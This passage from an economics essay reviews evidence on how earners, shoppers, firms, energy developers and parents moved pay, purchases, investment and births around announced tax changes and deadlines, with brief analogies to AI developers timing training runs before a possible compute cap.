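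A person counted as having moved pay if, compared with the same months of 2008, their pay was at least half a month's normal pay lower in December and at least half a month's higher in January. Some people meet this test by chance, but few did in other months, and the comparison group allows for that. Of those who would gain, only 2.7% moved any pay, about 1.5% moved November's pay as well as December's, and only 0.4% also moved October's, although the law would have allowed them to delay all their pay since July.

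### Control over the payment date

The next table combines results from this study with those from *Year-End Tax Planning of Top Management*, by Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov, which covers the 23,892 top managers in Denmark's private sector.

| Group | Share who delayed pay |
|---|---|
| Public-sector employees | none detected |
| Employees of private firms with 500 or more staff | about 1% |
| All private-sector employees who would gain | 2.7% |
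| Employees of private firms with fewer than 25 staff | 5–6% |
| The five best-paid people in each private firm | about 6% |
| Top managers without a December bonus | 5% |
| Chief executives and directors | 10% |
| Top managers with a December bonus | 28% |

Everyone in the table who earned more than the pay threshold faced the same change in tax rates, so different incentives cannot explain why one group moved pay more than another. Access to the person who decides the payment date explains it better. An employee of a small firm can ask the owner. In a large firm, the payroll department is unlikely to make an exception for an ordinary employee, and the firm may worry about its reputation. But the five best-paid people in large firms were as likely to delay their pay as those in small firms.

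Bonuses are easier to delay than regular salaries, because a firm decides on each bonus separately and can pay it a month later with one instruction, whereas a computer system pays salaries automatically. Managers who had received a bonus in December 2008 were more than five times as likely to delay pay as managers who had not. This may overstate the gap somewhat, because a manager who lost the December bonus to the recession automatically meets the first half of the test for delayed pay, although meeting the second half still requires unusually high pay in January.

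In both the American and British evidence, people moved income when they controlled its timing. American executives could exercise stock options without asking anyone and moved a month's pay or more, while their salaries stayed where they were. British owner-directors could set the dates of their own dividends, and their group moved about two months of income. AI developers probably also differ in how much control they have over timing. A company with its own chips can decide when to start a training run, but one that rents them also needs a cloud provider with spare capacity.

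Most people who could control when they were paid still didn't change the timing. Almost three quarters of the Danish managers with a December bonus took it at the usual time and paid the higher rate. Among employees in general, a lack of savings was part of the reason, since delaying a salary means living without it for a month. Of those whose savings covered less than a month of their normal spending money, 2.3% delayed their pay, compared with 3.0% of those with more than two months' worth.

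Ignorance mattered more. Kreiner and colleagues surveyed 878 people by telephone, asking when it would have been best to receive some extra pay and whether delaying it was legal. Only 17% of those who stood to gain answered both questions correctly. The interviews took place a year after the reform, so some people may have known at the time and forgotten. But even among those who answered correctly, only about 5.5% had moved any pay.

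Employees may find it harder to bring salary forward ahead of a tax rise than to delay it until after a cut, as in Denmark. An employer can delay salary by holding on to money it already owes, but to bring salary forward it has to pay for work not yet done, and it may not get the money back if the employee leaves. Bonuses for finished work and options that an executive can already exercise don't have this problem. But an executive who has exercised all of those options in December has none left to bring forward, however large the tax rise.

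## Goods, cars and homes bought before a tax rise

Unlike executives with a fixed number of stock options, shoppers rarely run out of purchases to bring forward, because shops hold inventory and most households could buy more than they do in a normal month. Their problem is storing the goods until they need them.

Many governments charge value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that shops usually include in the price on the label. When a government announces a higher rate, every household has a reason to buy some things early. Which things are worth buying early depends mainly on how long they last and how much they cost to store.

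### What is worth buying early

Laundry detergent keeps for years, so economists call it a storable good. If the tax is about to rise by two percentage points and the annual interest rate is 5%, holding a box of detergent costs about 0.4% of its price each month in interest. Buying a box early saves money if the household will need it within about five months. Households can't store haircuts or restaurant meals, and fresh fish keeps for a few days at most.

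For households that buy early, storage space and shopping time usually matter more than forgone interest. Cashin and Unayama (2012), in *Short-run Distributional Effects of VAT Rate Change*, found that households in larger homes and households with non-working members gained more from buying ahead of Japan's 1997 tax rise. An importer that expects a higher tariff similarly weighs the savings from buying early against the warehouse space it would need.

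Durable goods such as refrigerators work differently. The family starts using the new refrigerator at once and gives up what was left of the old one's life. Suppose a new one costs $1,000 and lasts ten years. Replacing the old one a month early wastes about $8, since $1,000 spread over 120 months is $8.33 a month. Beating the tax rise saves about $20, so buying early pays for anyone who would otherwise have replaced their refrigerator within about 2.4 months. Leaving interest aside, the rule is

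longest worthwhile move = tax saved as a share of the price × life of the good

The rule gives about three weeks for a coat that lasts three years and almost five months for a sofa that lasts twenty. If replacement dates are spread evenly through the year and everybody takes the saving, the result also equals the number of months of sales that move forward. A two-point rise would then pull forward 2.4 months of refrigerator sales. Some people would buy even earlier because they like having a newer model, but many more would probably not buy early just to save $20.

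The seller also has to deliver before the tax rises. German sales of large kitchen appliances jumped in December 2005, a month after the government announced a VAT rise that was still a year away. About half of the jump came from cookers, hobs and hoods, which people often buy as part of a fitted kitchen. Specialist kitchen and furniture shops made all of those extra sales. Customers may have ordered early because fitted kitchens take a long time to arrive, although a year seems longer than they would have needed.

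### Japan in 1997

Japan raised its VAT, called the Consumption Tax, from 3% to 5% on 1 April 1997. The rise is well suited to study because almost everything was taxable at a single rate, prices rose by just under 2% on the day, and the government had already cut income taxes to compensate households. Interest rates and incomes also hardly changed in the months around it.

The data come from a national survey in which about 8,000 households a month keep spending diaries, each for six months. In *The Household Expenditure Response to a Consumption Tax Rate Increase*, Cashin (2017) used the diaries of 129,380 households from 1992 to 2002 to estimate the usual seasonal pattern, then measured how much spending in 1997 differed from it.

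| Type of good | Before the rise | April 1997 | Months moved | Share reversed in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable (furniture, appliances, clothes) | +8% in February, +23% in March | −13% | 0.31 | 42% |
| Storable (detergent, toilet paper, drinks) | +9% in March | −7% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Perishable goods and services | +1.5% in March | little change | 0.015 | none visible |

Households therefore brought forward about nine days of normal spending on durables and less than three days of spending on storables. Both figures are far below what the tax saving could justify. Even if the average durable lasted only five years, under the rule above the saving would justify bringing forward more than a month of spending on durables.

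The amounts at stake help to explain this. *The Intertemporal Substitution and Income Effects of a VAT Rate Increase* (Cashin and Unayama, 2011) estimated that the average household spent an extra ¥30,231, or about $300, in the three months before the rise, which saved it about $6 in tax. Taxable spending was 0.6% above normal in January, 3.2% in February and 8.9% in March, which adds up to 0.13 months of normal spending, or four days. The government lost ¥26.5 billion, a quarter of one per cent of that year's VAT revenue.

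Within each group, spending rose most on the goods that last longest. It rose more on furniture and household appliances than on consumer electronics, and more on detergent and toilet paper than on food and drink. In March, people bought air conditioners they would not need until summer, and spending on them then dipped in July.

Car purchases hardly changed before the tax rise, although car prices rose by about 2% in April. Cashin suggests that the cost and trouble of getting rid of an old car put people off buying early. That cannot be the whole explanation, because German drivers had the same trouble ten years later and rushed to buy anyway.

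Households with incomes below the median responded almost exactly as much as those above it, so a shortage of cash does not seem to have held people back. The surge also does not look like part of a general upswing, since spending on untaxed items, mostly rent and school fees, did not change significantly.

### Early purchases and extra ones

Nearly all of the extra spending in Japan was on purchases that households would otherwise have made later. Cashin and Unayama added up the deviations from normal spending between January and November 1997 and found that the total was statistically indistinguishable from zero, both for durables and for spending overall.

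Perishable goods and services are a small exception. Spending on them rose before the tax increase without a matching dip in April, which suggests that people weren't merely stocking up on groceries at the end of March. Cashin argues that people spend more on perishables and services when they have more durable goods to use them with. The increase was small and only weakly significant, so it isn't strong evidence.

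Households mostly stored the goods they bought early, such as detergent, and did not use them much faster. Cashin separated purchases from use by fitting a model of household behaviour to the spending data. In the model, making consumption today 1% cheaper relative to consumption later raises today's consumption relative to later by only about 0.13%. This difference matters for AI because a compute cap would restrict the use of chips rather than their purchase. A developer that had stockpiled chips would still have to finish its training run before the cap took effect.

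### Why the rush comes in the last weeks

Japanese households had plenty of warning. The 1994 law set April 1997 as the target date for the tax rise, and parliament confirmed it in June 1996. The opposition, which had promised to postpone the rise, narrowly lost an election that October, and the government settled the matter in its budget on 26 December. Newspapers covered the tax heavily throughout the second half of 1996, yet spending did not respond until January 1997.

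Cashin and Unayama think households were waiting until the rise was certain. That is plausible, but households already sure of the rise would mostly have waited too, because a refrigerator bought in March saves as much tax as one bought the previous October, and waiting gives them five more months of use from the old one.

Germany is a good test because its government announced in November 2005, about 14 months ahead, that the standard VAT rate would rise from 16% to 19%, and there was much less doubt about whether this would happen. According to Deutsche Bundesbank's *Price and volume effects of VAT increase on 1 January 2007* (2008), surveys showed consumers becoming keener to make large purchases as soon as the plan came out, but their spending on durables did not rise noticeably until the last quarter of 2006. So for goods that shops have in stock, longer notice does not necessarily produce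 a longer rush.

The surveys also exaggerated the size of the response. D'Acunto, Hoang and Weber, in *The Effect of Unconventional Fiscal Policy on Consumption Expenditure*, compared Germans with similar households in other European countries and found that the announcement raised Germans' willingness to buy durables by 34%. But actual spending on durables rose only 5% from 2005 to 2006.

### Cars, furniture and the rest of the budget in Germany

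German households registered about 25% more new cars in the last quarter of 2006 than in the quarter before, after seasonal adjustment. The increase equals about three quarters of a month's normal registrations. The true figure is slightly higher, because the rush began in September and raised the quarter used for comparison. Shops selling furniture, appliances and home improvement materials sold 7% more, an increase of about 0.2 months' normal sales. Many drivers also filled their tanks at the end of December.

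In 2007, spending on durables fell by somewhat more than it had risen in 2006. If 2005 spending was normal, durables worth up to 0.6 months of spending moved into 2006. The two annual changes don't directly give the reversal share, because an equal fall from the higher 2006 level would only return spending to about its 2005 level.

German households paid for some of their early purchases by cutting back elsewhere. The Bundesbank found that they spent less on non-durable goods in the second half of 2006 than it would have expected without the tax rise, and that demand for semi-durable goods was weak. It estimated the net effect from the household saving rate, which had been rising slightly each year but stayed at 10.5% in 2006 before reaching 10.9% in 2007. Comparing this with a steady rise suggests that early purchases raised total consumer spending in 2006 by only about 0.1%. Price rises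 ahead of the tax account for all of that increase, so the net effect in real terms was close to zero.

The estimate is rough, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the savings rate would double it or wipe it out. But the contrast with car sales is too large to be a measurement error. Purchases of one kind can rise sharply while total spending barely changes if people spend less on other things, as some American companies did when they cut investment to pay special dividends in 2012. Similarly, a developer could train a large model early by taking chips from its other work, and a count of large training runs would then overstate the increase in total computing.

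### Japan in 2014 and 2019

Japan's next rise, from 5% to 8% in April 2014, is harder to interpret. Parliament passed the law in 2012, but a new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had other economic plans and did not confirm the rise until 1 October 2013, six months before it took effect. This time the government offered most households no compensation.

Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2014) reported that private consumption grew by 2.0% in the quarter before the tax rise and fell by 5.0% in the quarter after it. If consumption would otherwise have stayed at its late 2013 level, the extra spending before the rise was equal to 0.06 months of consumption, and the shortfall in the next quarter alone was about one and a half times as large. Bringing purchases forward can reduce later spending only by the amount brought forward, so something else must have lowered spending as well.

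The most likely cause is that the tax made households poorer. In *The Impact of a Permanent Income Shock on Consumption*, Cashin and Unayama (2016) estimated that consumption of perishable goods and services, which people cannot hoard, fell by 5.2% after Abe's announcement, after allowing for changes in timing. That is close to the loss of purchasing power from the planned increase to 10%. But if households cut back as early as October, the level in late 2013 already reflects much of the cut, and early purchases that autumn may explain some of the gap instead.

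Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2019) compared the two rushes by measuring how far consumption in the last quarter before each rise exceeded the average for that fiscal year. The excess was ¥1.3 trillion at an annual rate in 1997 and ¥3.3 trillion in 2014, or about ¥0.3 trillion and ¥0.8 trillion in the quarter itself. The 2014 rush was about two and a half times as large as the 1997 one, although the tax rise was only one and a half times as large. One reason may be that people in 2014 were preparing for a rise of five points rather than three, since the law provided for a further increase to 10% in October 2015.

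The government postponed that increase until October 2019. Forecasters disagreed about how people would respond. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting expected a rush of purchases worth about ¥2.6 trillion at an annual rate. Daiwa Institute of Research, in *Thorough analysis of consumption tax hike countermeasures and their effects* (2019), expected a smaller rush than in 2014, partly because the tax rise was smaller and partly because people still had the homes and durable goods they had bought five years earlier.

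Monthly figures look quite different from the quarterly ones, which seemed to prove Daiwa right. In the quarterly figures, durable goods added 0.6 percentage points to economic growth in the quarter before the 2014 rise and only 0.1 points in the quarter before the 2019 one. For monthly figures, the Japan Economic Foundation's *It Was Weaker Than Last Time, But* uses the Bank of Japan's index of consumption. The table compares this index with its level a year before each rise.

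| | Last month before the rise | First month after | Share reversed in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All consumption, 2014 | +5.4% | −3.5% | 65% |
| All consumption, 2019 | +4.6% | −3.1% | 67% |
| Durable goods, 2014 | +22.5% | −12.4% | 55% |
| Durable goods, 2019 | +27.3% | −17.5% | 64% |

The 2019 rush for durable goods was larger in its final month than the 2014 rush was. It seems to have started later, and weak summer sales offset part of it in the quarterly total. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that sales at appliance stores were below the previous year's in July, when a late end to the rainy season hurt demand for air conditioners. In September they were at least 70% above the previous year's in many regions, and in October they were about 20% below.

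Appliance stores in those regions therefore sold about 0.7 months' worth of extra goods in September, and lower sales had offset less than a third of that by the end of October. A typhoon and heavy rain shortened opening hours in October, so the tax did not cause all of that fall. Household spending as a whole fell 5.1% in October 2019, compared with 4.6% in April 2014, according to *Household Spending Drops and Business Confidence Worsens Following Tax Hike*. Spending on furniture and household goods was still down 13.1% in November.

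The large September surge is evidence against Daiwa's argument about goods people already owned. A family that replaced its refrigerator three months early in 2014 would need the next one about three months early too. A rush should therefore have little effect on sales five years later, unless people had bought far ahead of their needs.

The three Japanese tax rises provide no evidence that the final month's surge in purchases grows in proportion to the tax rise. The 2014 rise was 50% larger than the other two, but durable purchases in the last month were 23% above normal in 1997, 22.5% above the previous year's level in 2014 and 27% above the previous year's level in 2019. This comparison is only a hint, because the measures differ and the 2014 rush was probably spread over more months.

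### Homes

Homes last longer than anything else a household buys. By the rule for refrigerators, it would be worth buying a house with a fifty-year life a full year early to avoid a two-point tax rise. But people seldom move because their home has worn out, and moving has large costs, so the rule poorly predicts when they will buy.

VAT also affects new building and repairs more directly than the sale of an existing house. The Bundesbank found that Germans brought forward home building as well as shopping before VAT rose in January 2007, with private housing investment stronger in the second half of 2006 and weaker in 2007. Building a home early is harder than shopping early, because a family has to find a plot and a builder months ahead, and builders can only take on so much work before the deadline.

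### When shops raise prices first

The calculations so far assume that prices rise by the full amount of the tax rise on the day it takes effect. In Germany, just under 30% of the effect on consumer prices had already occurred in 2006, about a third occurred at the start of 2007, and the rest followed later that year. Only about one in twenty men's hairdressers raised prices on that date by exactly the amount of the tax rise, and a third had not changed their prices by the end of 2007.

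Passing on the German rise in full would have added 2.6% to prices. By December, shops had already passed on almost a third of that, so a customer who bought then saved less than 2% by not waiting. Shops gained part of what the customer would have saved, much as the car dealer in the earlier example did by cutting the usual discount.

Buettner and Madzharova (2020), in *Unit Sales and Price Effects of Pre-announced Consumption Tax Reforms*, found the same pattern across 22 European countries. They had monthly sales and prices for individual models of refrigerators, washing machines and other large appliances from 2004 to 2013, a period with 33 changes in standard VAT rates. They compared each model's sales with sales of the same model in countries where the tax had not changed. Comparing sales of the same model avoids a common problem with spending data, in which a switch to more expensive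 models looks like an increase in quantity.

Shops passed on about a third of a tax change in the two months before it took effect and the rest within two months afterwards. In the last month before an increase, sales rose by 2.5% for each percentage point of tax. They then fell sharply and settled about 2% below their original level.

A three-point rise would therefore bring forward less than a tenth of a month's appliance sales. Per point of tax, that is about a fifth of the response of durable purchases in Japan in March 1997. Some of the difference is probably because prices changed gradually in Europe, while Japanese prices rose almost all at once and the government had told the public to expect it. The European average also includes tax changes that governments announced at short notice.

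The reversal share is misleading here because the 2% fall in sales is lasting. Losing 2% of sales every month cancels a one-off gain of 2.5% within two months, even without counting the sharp initial drop, and after a year the total loss would be many times the gain.

Shoppers' beliefs about prices also matter, because a household that sees no price difference has no reason to buy early. Germany cut VAT by three percentage points for the second half of 2020, and people knew the old rate would return in January. Bachmann, Born and colleagues (2025) found that people who thought shops had passed on most of the cut increased their spending on durable goods relative to other people. Their relative spending on semi-durable goods rose by less.

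### American sales taxes

US sales taxes should be easier to overlook, because shops add them at the till instead of including them in the shelf price. States and local governments set the rates and change them often. The American Economic Association's *How do consumers respond to increases in sales tax?* counts more than 3,000 changes since 2004.

Baker, Johnson and Kueng (2021), in *Shopping for Lower Sales Tax Rates*, found that households stock up on storable goods before a sales tax rise. They also change their spending on tax-exempt goods in much the same way, although buying those early saves no tax. Baker and colleagues' explanation is that each shopping trip takes some time and travel however much a household buys. Someone who drives to the supermarket to stock up on taxed detergent may as well fill the trolley with untaxed food, and can then put off the next trip.

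Untaxed spending did not change in Japan in 1997, but it consisted mostly of rent and school fees, which people don't buy on the same shopping trips as taxed goods. The American result is a reason to be careful about using untaxed goods as a comparison group, because if people buy them early too, the comparison understates the shift.

American households also shop more online and across borders when their local tax goes up, and they keep doing so long after the rise. These purchases have moved to another place rather than to an earlier date, so local shops are unlikely to regain them as households use up their stockpiles.

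## Building and producing early when capacity is limited

Shoppers who buy before a tax rise mostly buy goods that shops already have in stock, and investors can sell shares quickly and easily. But a company that builds a factory early needs workers, equipment, permits and often a grid connection sooner than anyone had planned.

Suppose builders in a county put up 100 barns a year, and the government announces that a subsidy worth 5% of the cost will end in twelve months. Farmers who expected to need a barn in the next year or two now want one this year. Builders can expand, but overtime and extra crews raise their costs. If a 1% higher price leads them to build 10% more barns, they put up about 150 barns and charge about 5% more. At that price, farmers no longer gain from hurrying. If builders cannot expand at all, they put up the usual 100 barns and still charge about 5% more, so they end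 up with the subsidy. They might also pause work on half-finished houses to build barns, in which case the county gets more barns but no more construction overall.

The elasticity of supply is the percentage increase in output when the price rises 1%. It is 10 when the builders can expand and zero when they cannot.

### Why long-lived investment should respond most

The price rises by about 5% in both cases because barns last so long, as House and Shapiro (2008) argue in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*. Farmers get nearly all the use of a barn many years after building it, so a barn is worth almost the same whether it goes up this year or next. They will keep ordering until the extra cost of building in a rush equals the subsidy. By the rule for refrigerators, a 5% saving justifies building a barn with a fifty-year life up to two and a half years early.

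The size of the response then depends only on how easily builders can expand:

percentage increase in investment ≈ elasticity of supply × percentage cut in the after-tax price

This approximation works best for long-lived goods and short-lived subsidies. House and Shapiro checked it by solving their full model with an elasticity of supply of 10. For a structure that loses 2% of its value a year and a subsidy that lasts one year, the price rises by 95% of the subsidy, so the approximation is nearly exact. For equipment that loses 25% a year and a subsidy that lasts two years, the price rises by only about half the subsidy, and investment rises by correspondingly less. Computer chips are closer to the second case.

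The model also predicts that investment will return to normal after the deadline, without a slump. Farmers who built early will need fewer barns later, but that reduction is spread over decades. A reversal share measured over the first year or two would therefore be close to zero, even if farmers would have built every extra barn later anyway.

### Bonus depreciation, 2002 to 2004

US companies normally deduct the cost of new equipment from their taxable income over several years. The tax code sets the period for each type of property, from 3 years for some racehorses to 39 years for office buildings. A March 2002 law let companies deduct 30% of the cost immediately, and a May 2003 law raised this to 50%. This "bonus depreciation" covered property with a period of 20 years or less, and companies generally had to put the property into use by the end of 2004.

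The bonus only let companies take their deductions sooner, so it was worth most where the normal wait was longest. The table shows House and Shapiro's figures for the bonus's value at an interest rate of 5%. The last column shows the formula's results using their estimates of the elasticity of supply, which range from about 6 to 14.

| Type of property | Deduction period | Price cut from 30% bonus | Price cut from 50% bonus | Implied rise in investment, 50% bonus |
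|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, light vehicles | 5 years | 0.8% | 1.3% | 8–18% |
| General equipment | 7 years | 1.1% | 1.8% | 11–25% |
| Pipelines, radio towers | 15 years | 2.3% | 3.9% | 23–54% |
| Farm buildings, water utilities | 20 years | 2.9% | 4.8% | 29–67% |
| Offices, warehouses | 39 years | none | none | none |

To estimate the elasticity, House and Shapiro used data from 1965 to 2000 to forecast investment in 36 types of property up to 2006, then compared the forecasts with what companies spent. The US was coming out of a recession, so total investment would have been a poor guide to the effect of the tax break. Comparing types of property avoids much of this problem, because there is no obvious reason why the recession would have reduced investment in warehouses but not in farm buildings.

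The pattern closely matched the theory. Investment rose sharply in the types with 15- and 20-year periods, rose less in equipment with shorter periods, and did not jump in offices, warehouses and other buildings that did not qualify. The elasticity is 6 to 8 if the method uses consumer spending to represent the state of the economy, and 13 to 15 if it lets general economic conditions vary freely from quarter to quarter.

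If companies had kept up the implied increase for the full 18 months of the 50% bonus, they would have brought forward 5 to 12 months of normal investment in the most favoured types. That is as large as the 1986 rush to sell assets. The figure is probably too high, because one version of the estimates shows the effect fading during 2003 and 2004. The favoured types are also a small part of total investment, and House and Shapiro put the effect on the whole US economy at only $10 billion to $20 billion.

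### Who could expand, and what happened to prices

Prices should have risen by almost the full value of the subsidy, but House and Shapiro found no sign that they did. This is weak evidence that prices didn't rise, because the expected increase was at most 5% and the price data for individual types were off by 10% to 20% for other reasons. Prices also don't reflect some of the effects of hurrying, such as the disruption inside a company that installs a lot of equipment at once.

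In a 1998 study of earlier investment tax breaks, Goolsbee found that prices rose by about 70% of the subsidy and concluded that suppliers had little room to expand. House and Shapiro disagree with this inference because their model predicts a higher price whatever the elasticity of supply. They also suggest that the earlier tax breaks were broader than bonus depreciation. The earlier ones covered most equipment, so all the suppliers were busy at once. Bonus depreciation favoured farm buildings over offices, so a firm that normally built offices could switch to farm buildings for a year.

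The high elasticity therefore partly reflects how easily builders can switch between kinds of work. An industry where every company wants the same scarce input at once would have much less room to shift resources this way.

### When the deadline is for finishing

Companies began to respond to the bonus before the 2002 law passed, but the effect of its expiry is much harder to see in the data. In some estimates, investment in the favoured types was still unusually high in 2005 and 2006.

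Construction time is part of the explanation. A company that needed 18 months to build a pipeline had to start by the middle of 2003 to finish by December 2004, and after that the incentive to start was gone. Congress recognized the problem and gave some large, slow projects an extra year. An AI developer that had to complete a training run by a set date would also face an earlier deadline for starting it.

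Firms also had other reasons not to hurry to invest before the bonus ended. Small businesses had a separate allowance that let them deduct up to $100,000 of investment at once, and Congress extended it to 2007. Many people also expected the bonus itself to be extended, including 62% of business economists in a January 2004 survey.

### Challenges to the estimates

Cohen and Cummins concluded in 2006 that bonus depreciation had been ineffective. They compared property depreciated over five years or less with property depreciated over seven years or more. House and Shapiro object that most investment is depreciated over either five or seven years, so the comparison was effectively between price cuts of 1.3% and 1.8%. Even with House and Shapiro's high elasticities, that half-point gap would make investment differ by only 3% to 7%, which is easy to miss.

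More awkwardly for the theory, Knittel found in tax returns that many companies, especially small ones, did not claim the bonus on investments that qualified. House and Shapiro reply that the companies that do respond can still drive the price up to the level the theory predicts. That defends the theory's prediction about prices, but companies that overlooked the bonus cannot have invested early to get it.

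Later studies disagree about the size of the response. Zwick and Mahon (2014), in *Do Financial Frictions Amplify Fiscal Policy?*, used data on more than 120,000 firms and estimated that the bonus raised their equipment investment by an average of 17.3% between 2001 and 2004. That falls within the range that House and Shapiro's elasticities imply for general equipment. Chen and Dauchy (2014), in *Tax-adjusted Q Model with Intangible Assets*, found only a moderate response. The evidence seems to favor a large response to a small price cut, though these studies mostly measure how much more companies invested and do not establish how much of that investment they would otherwise have made later.

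### A deadline for starting: US wind and solar

US wind and solar developers recently faced a deadline for starting work, with years left to finish it. Their federal tax credits are worth at least 30% of a project's cost and, under earlier law, would not have begun to phase out until 2032. A budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 gave developers until 4 July 2026 to start construction. Those who started in 2025 have until the end of 2029 to finish, according to The Tax Adviser, and those who started in 2026 have until the end of 2030. Developers who missed the deadline must have their projects running by the end of 2027 to get the credits.

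Earlier drafts of the law allowed only 60 days to start. Canary Media's *Wind and solar developers face a year of hard calls* calls the longer period the most important change in the final version, because developers have little control over when a project can connect to the grid.

### What counted as a start

The tax authority had long accepted either "physical work of a significant nature" or spending 5% of a project's total cost as evidence that construction had begun. The spending test was easier to meet quickly. On a $100 million solar farm, $5 million spent on equipment could preserve a credit of at least $30 million before anyone had broken ground.

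In August 2025 the Treasury removed the spending test for all but small solar projects, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *IRS Makes It More Difficult for Solar and Wind Facilities to Qualify* (2025) explains. Other developers could use the test until 2 September, and after that they had to do physical work. They also had to finish within the four-year window or show that they had built continuously.

A federal court struck down the change on 6 June 2026, four weeks before the deadline. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the court faulted the tax authority for not properly considering how much the industry had relied on the old test. A tax lawyer interviewed for *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance* (Acharya, 2026) said the ruling was unlikely to change much in the time left.

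Most of the large developers had acted long before. Some had been securing credits since mid-2024, a year before the law passed, and had locked in 10 to 15 gigawatts (GW) each (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), according to Canary Media's *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump's obstacle course for tax credits*. Projects that started before 2026 also escaped new limits on parts from certain foreign suppliers, and *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026), from the US solar trade association SEIA, finds that developers had secured most of the large solar projects by the end of 2025.

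### Paperwork and building

Developers secured credits for far more solar capacity than they can build in a year. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) gives the total, and SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* gives the figure for 2025. Pickerel (2026) gives the figures for the first two quarters of 2026, and Solar Builder's *U.S. adds 11.4 GW of solar capacity in Q2* (2026) gives the forecast.

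| US solar capacity | GW |
|---|---|
| Secured for tax credits by 4 July 2026 | 216–240 |
| Built in 2024 | about 50 |
| Built in 2025 | 43.2 |
| Built in the first half of 2026 | 19.2 |
| Forecast to be built each year to 2031 | about 44 |

The secured projects equal five to five and a half years of building at the 2025 pace. But developers built less in 2025 than in 2024, and in the first half of 2026 they built less than half of the 2025 total. At the forecast pace, they would build about 198 GW between July 2026 and the end of 2030, so some secured projects would miss their completion date even if nobody built any other solar power.

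The deadline may even have slowed completions for a while. Developers connected nearly 40% less large-scale solar in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. According to SEIA, this was because the new dates made it more urgent to start projects and less urgent to finish them by the end of the year.

Building rose to 11.4 GW in the second quarter of 2026, from 7.5 GW a year earlier, and Pickerel attributes this to developers hurrying to beat the July deadline. That is doubtful, because the deadline did not require anyone to finish building. A solar farm that came online in June must have started construction well before then, and if it already had its credit, it would have kept it even if it had opened in August.

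Starting projects was not always easy either, although some developers sped up. OCI Energy, a Texas developer, started nine projects in the first five months of 2026, after six in all of 2025. But *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* (Groom, 2026) reports that a Californian company that typically does 15 projects a year said it had secured credits for only about ten. Wind developers secured just 16 GW on land and 7 GW at sea. An executive at the solar developer Silicon Ranch told Hering and Errick (2026) that planning, permits, grid upgrades and construction "simply can't be rushed".

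Many secured projects still had no buyer for their power in June 2026. Law360's *Clean-Energy Projects Face Scrutiny After Tax Credit Rush* reports that investors and buyers also began to question whether the hurried work counted as a start. If the tax authority later rejects some of that work, the developers affected will have spent the money for nothing.

The credits will still affect how much developers build. *IRA clean energy gains mostly on track despite OBBBA, says MIT study* (DiGangi, 2026) reports an estimate that developers will add 74% of the clean capacity they would have added under the earlier law. Another research group expects large-scale additions to shrink in the early 2030s, once the secured projects are complete. The early start may therefore shift some building from the 2030s into the late 2020s, at a fairly steady yearly pace.

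Developers with secured projects may also keep part of the subsidy, as the barn builders did. The broker LevelTen Energy expects prices in new power contracts to rise by 40% to 50% without the credits, while the head of OCI Energy expects a rise of 20% to 30%. Buyers who need power by 2030 will compete for the projects that still have credits, so the owners of those projects can charge more.

A separate tax credit for homeowners' rooftop solar expired at the end of 2025, and companies hurried to sell and install systems before then. REGlobal reports that a shortage of solar panels held back completions in the third quarter of 2025. Homeowners needed a finished system to get the credit, so the supply of panels limited how many could act early, whereas large developers could secure their credit by doing a small part of the work. A compute cap that exempted every training run already under way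 would similarly reward AI developers for starting runs they had no capacity to finish soon.

### Coal before the US sulphur limits

Owners of coal, oil and gas have a reason to produce early if they expect a limit on fossil fuels. Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne of coal for $50 today and expects climate rules to push the price down to $40 in five years. The owner does better by digging up the coal now and investing the money than by waiting. If every owner does this, today's price falls, power plants burn more coal, and emissions rise before the rules begin. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this possibility the green paradox.

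Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?*, looked for a green paradox before the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power plants. Congress passed the law in 1990, and the limits began at the dirtiest plants in 1995, so mines and plants had more than four years' notice. The theory predicts that in the meantime coal would get cheaper, plants would burn more of it, and they would shift towards high-sulphur coal, which would lose the most value under the limits.

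Di Maria and colleagues examined the price, quantity and sulphur content of coal delivered to US power plants. They found strong evidence that prices fell, and the quantity may have risen somewhat. But plants did not switch to coal with more sulphur. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox.

Limited capacity could explain why power plants burned so little extra coal when the price clearly fell. A plant can stockpile cheap coal, but it can burn only as much as its boilers can handle and its customers' electricity use requires. Limited capacity cannot explain why plants didn't switch to dirtier coal, since they could have burned the same amount of a different kind. The other regulations probably mattered more in that decision.

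The episode is an imperfect guide to what would happen before a carbon limit. A plant could meet the sulphur limits by buying cleaner coal or fitting equipment to remove sulphur, so owners of low-sulphur coal had no reason to sell early. A tight carbon limit would threaten demand for all coal. Di Maria and colleagues complain in a later paper, *Going Full Circle*, that most research on the green paradox consists of stylized models and does not examine whether the effect is large enough to matter for policy.

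### Births around a deadline

Parents can time a birth only within narrow physical limits. In May 2004 the Australian government announced a payment of A$3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July. The announcement came seven weeks ahead, so everyone who could gain from waiting was already pregnant.

Births dipped in the last days of June and then jumped. According to O'Shea's *How a New Law Created Australia's Largest Birthday*, just over 1,000 babies were born on 1 July, more than on any other day on record, while 30 June was among the lowest 1% of weekdays for births in 30 years. Gans and Leigh (2009), in *Born on the first of July*, estimate that parents moved over 1,000 births, about a quarter of them by more than two weeks. Parents did this mostly by rescheduling caesarean sections and induced labours.

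Australia had about 250,000 births a year at the time, so parents moved roughly as many births as normally occurred in a day and a half, or 0.05 months. The payment was large, and parents knew the exact date. But a pregnant woman can delay a planned operation only for a limited time, and cannot delay labour that begins on its own.

American parents have a reason to hurry instead, because a baby born on 31 December brings a full year of child-related tax benefits. My Money Blog quotes a New York Times estimate that about 5,000 of the 70,000 babies due in the first week of January may arrive early partly for tax reasons. Tax probably explains fewer early births than that, because families and doctors also prefer to avoid the holiday, and some health insurance is more generous in December, when patients have already paid that year's share of their costs. LaLumia, Sallee and Turner's *New Evidence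 on Taxes and the Timing of Birth* finds that an extra $1,000 in tax benefits raises the chance of a late December birth by only about one percentage point.

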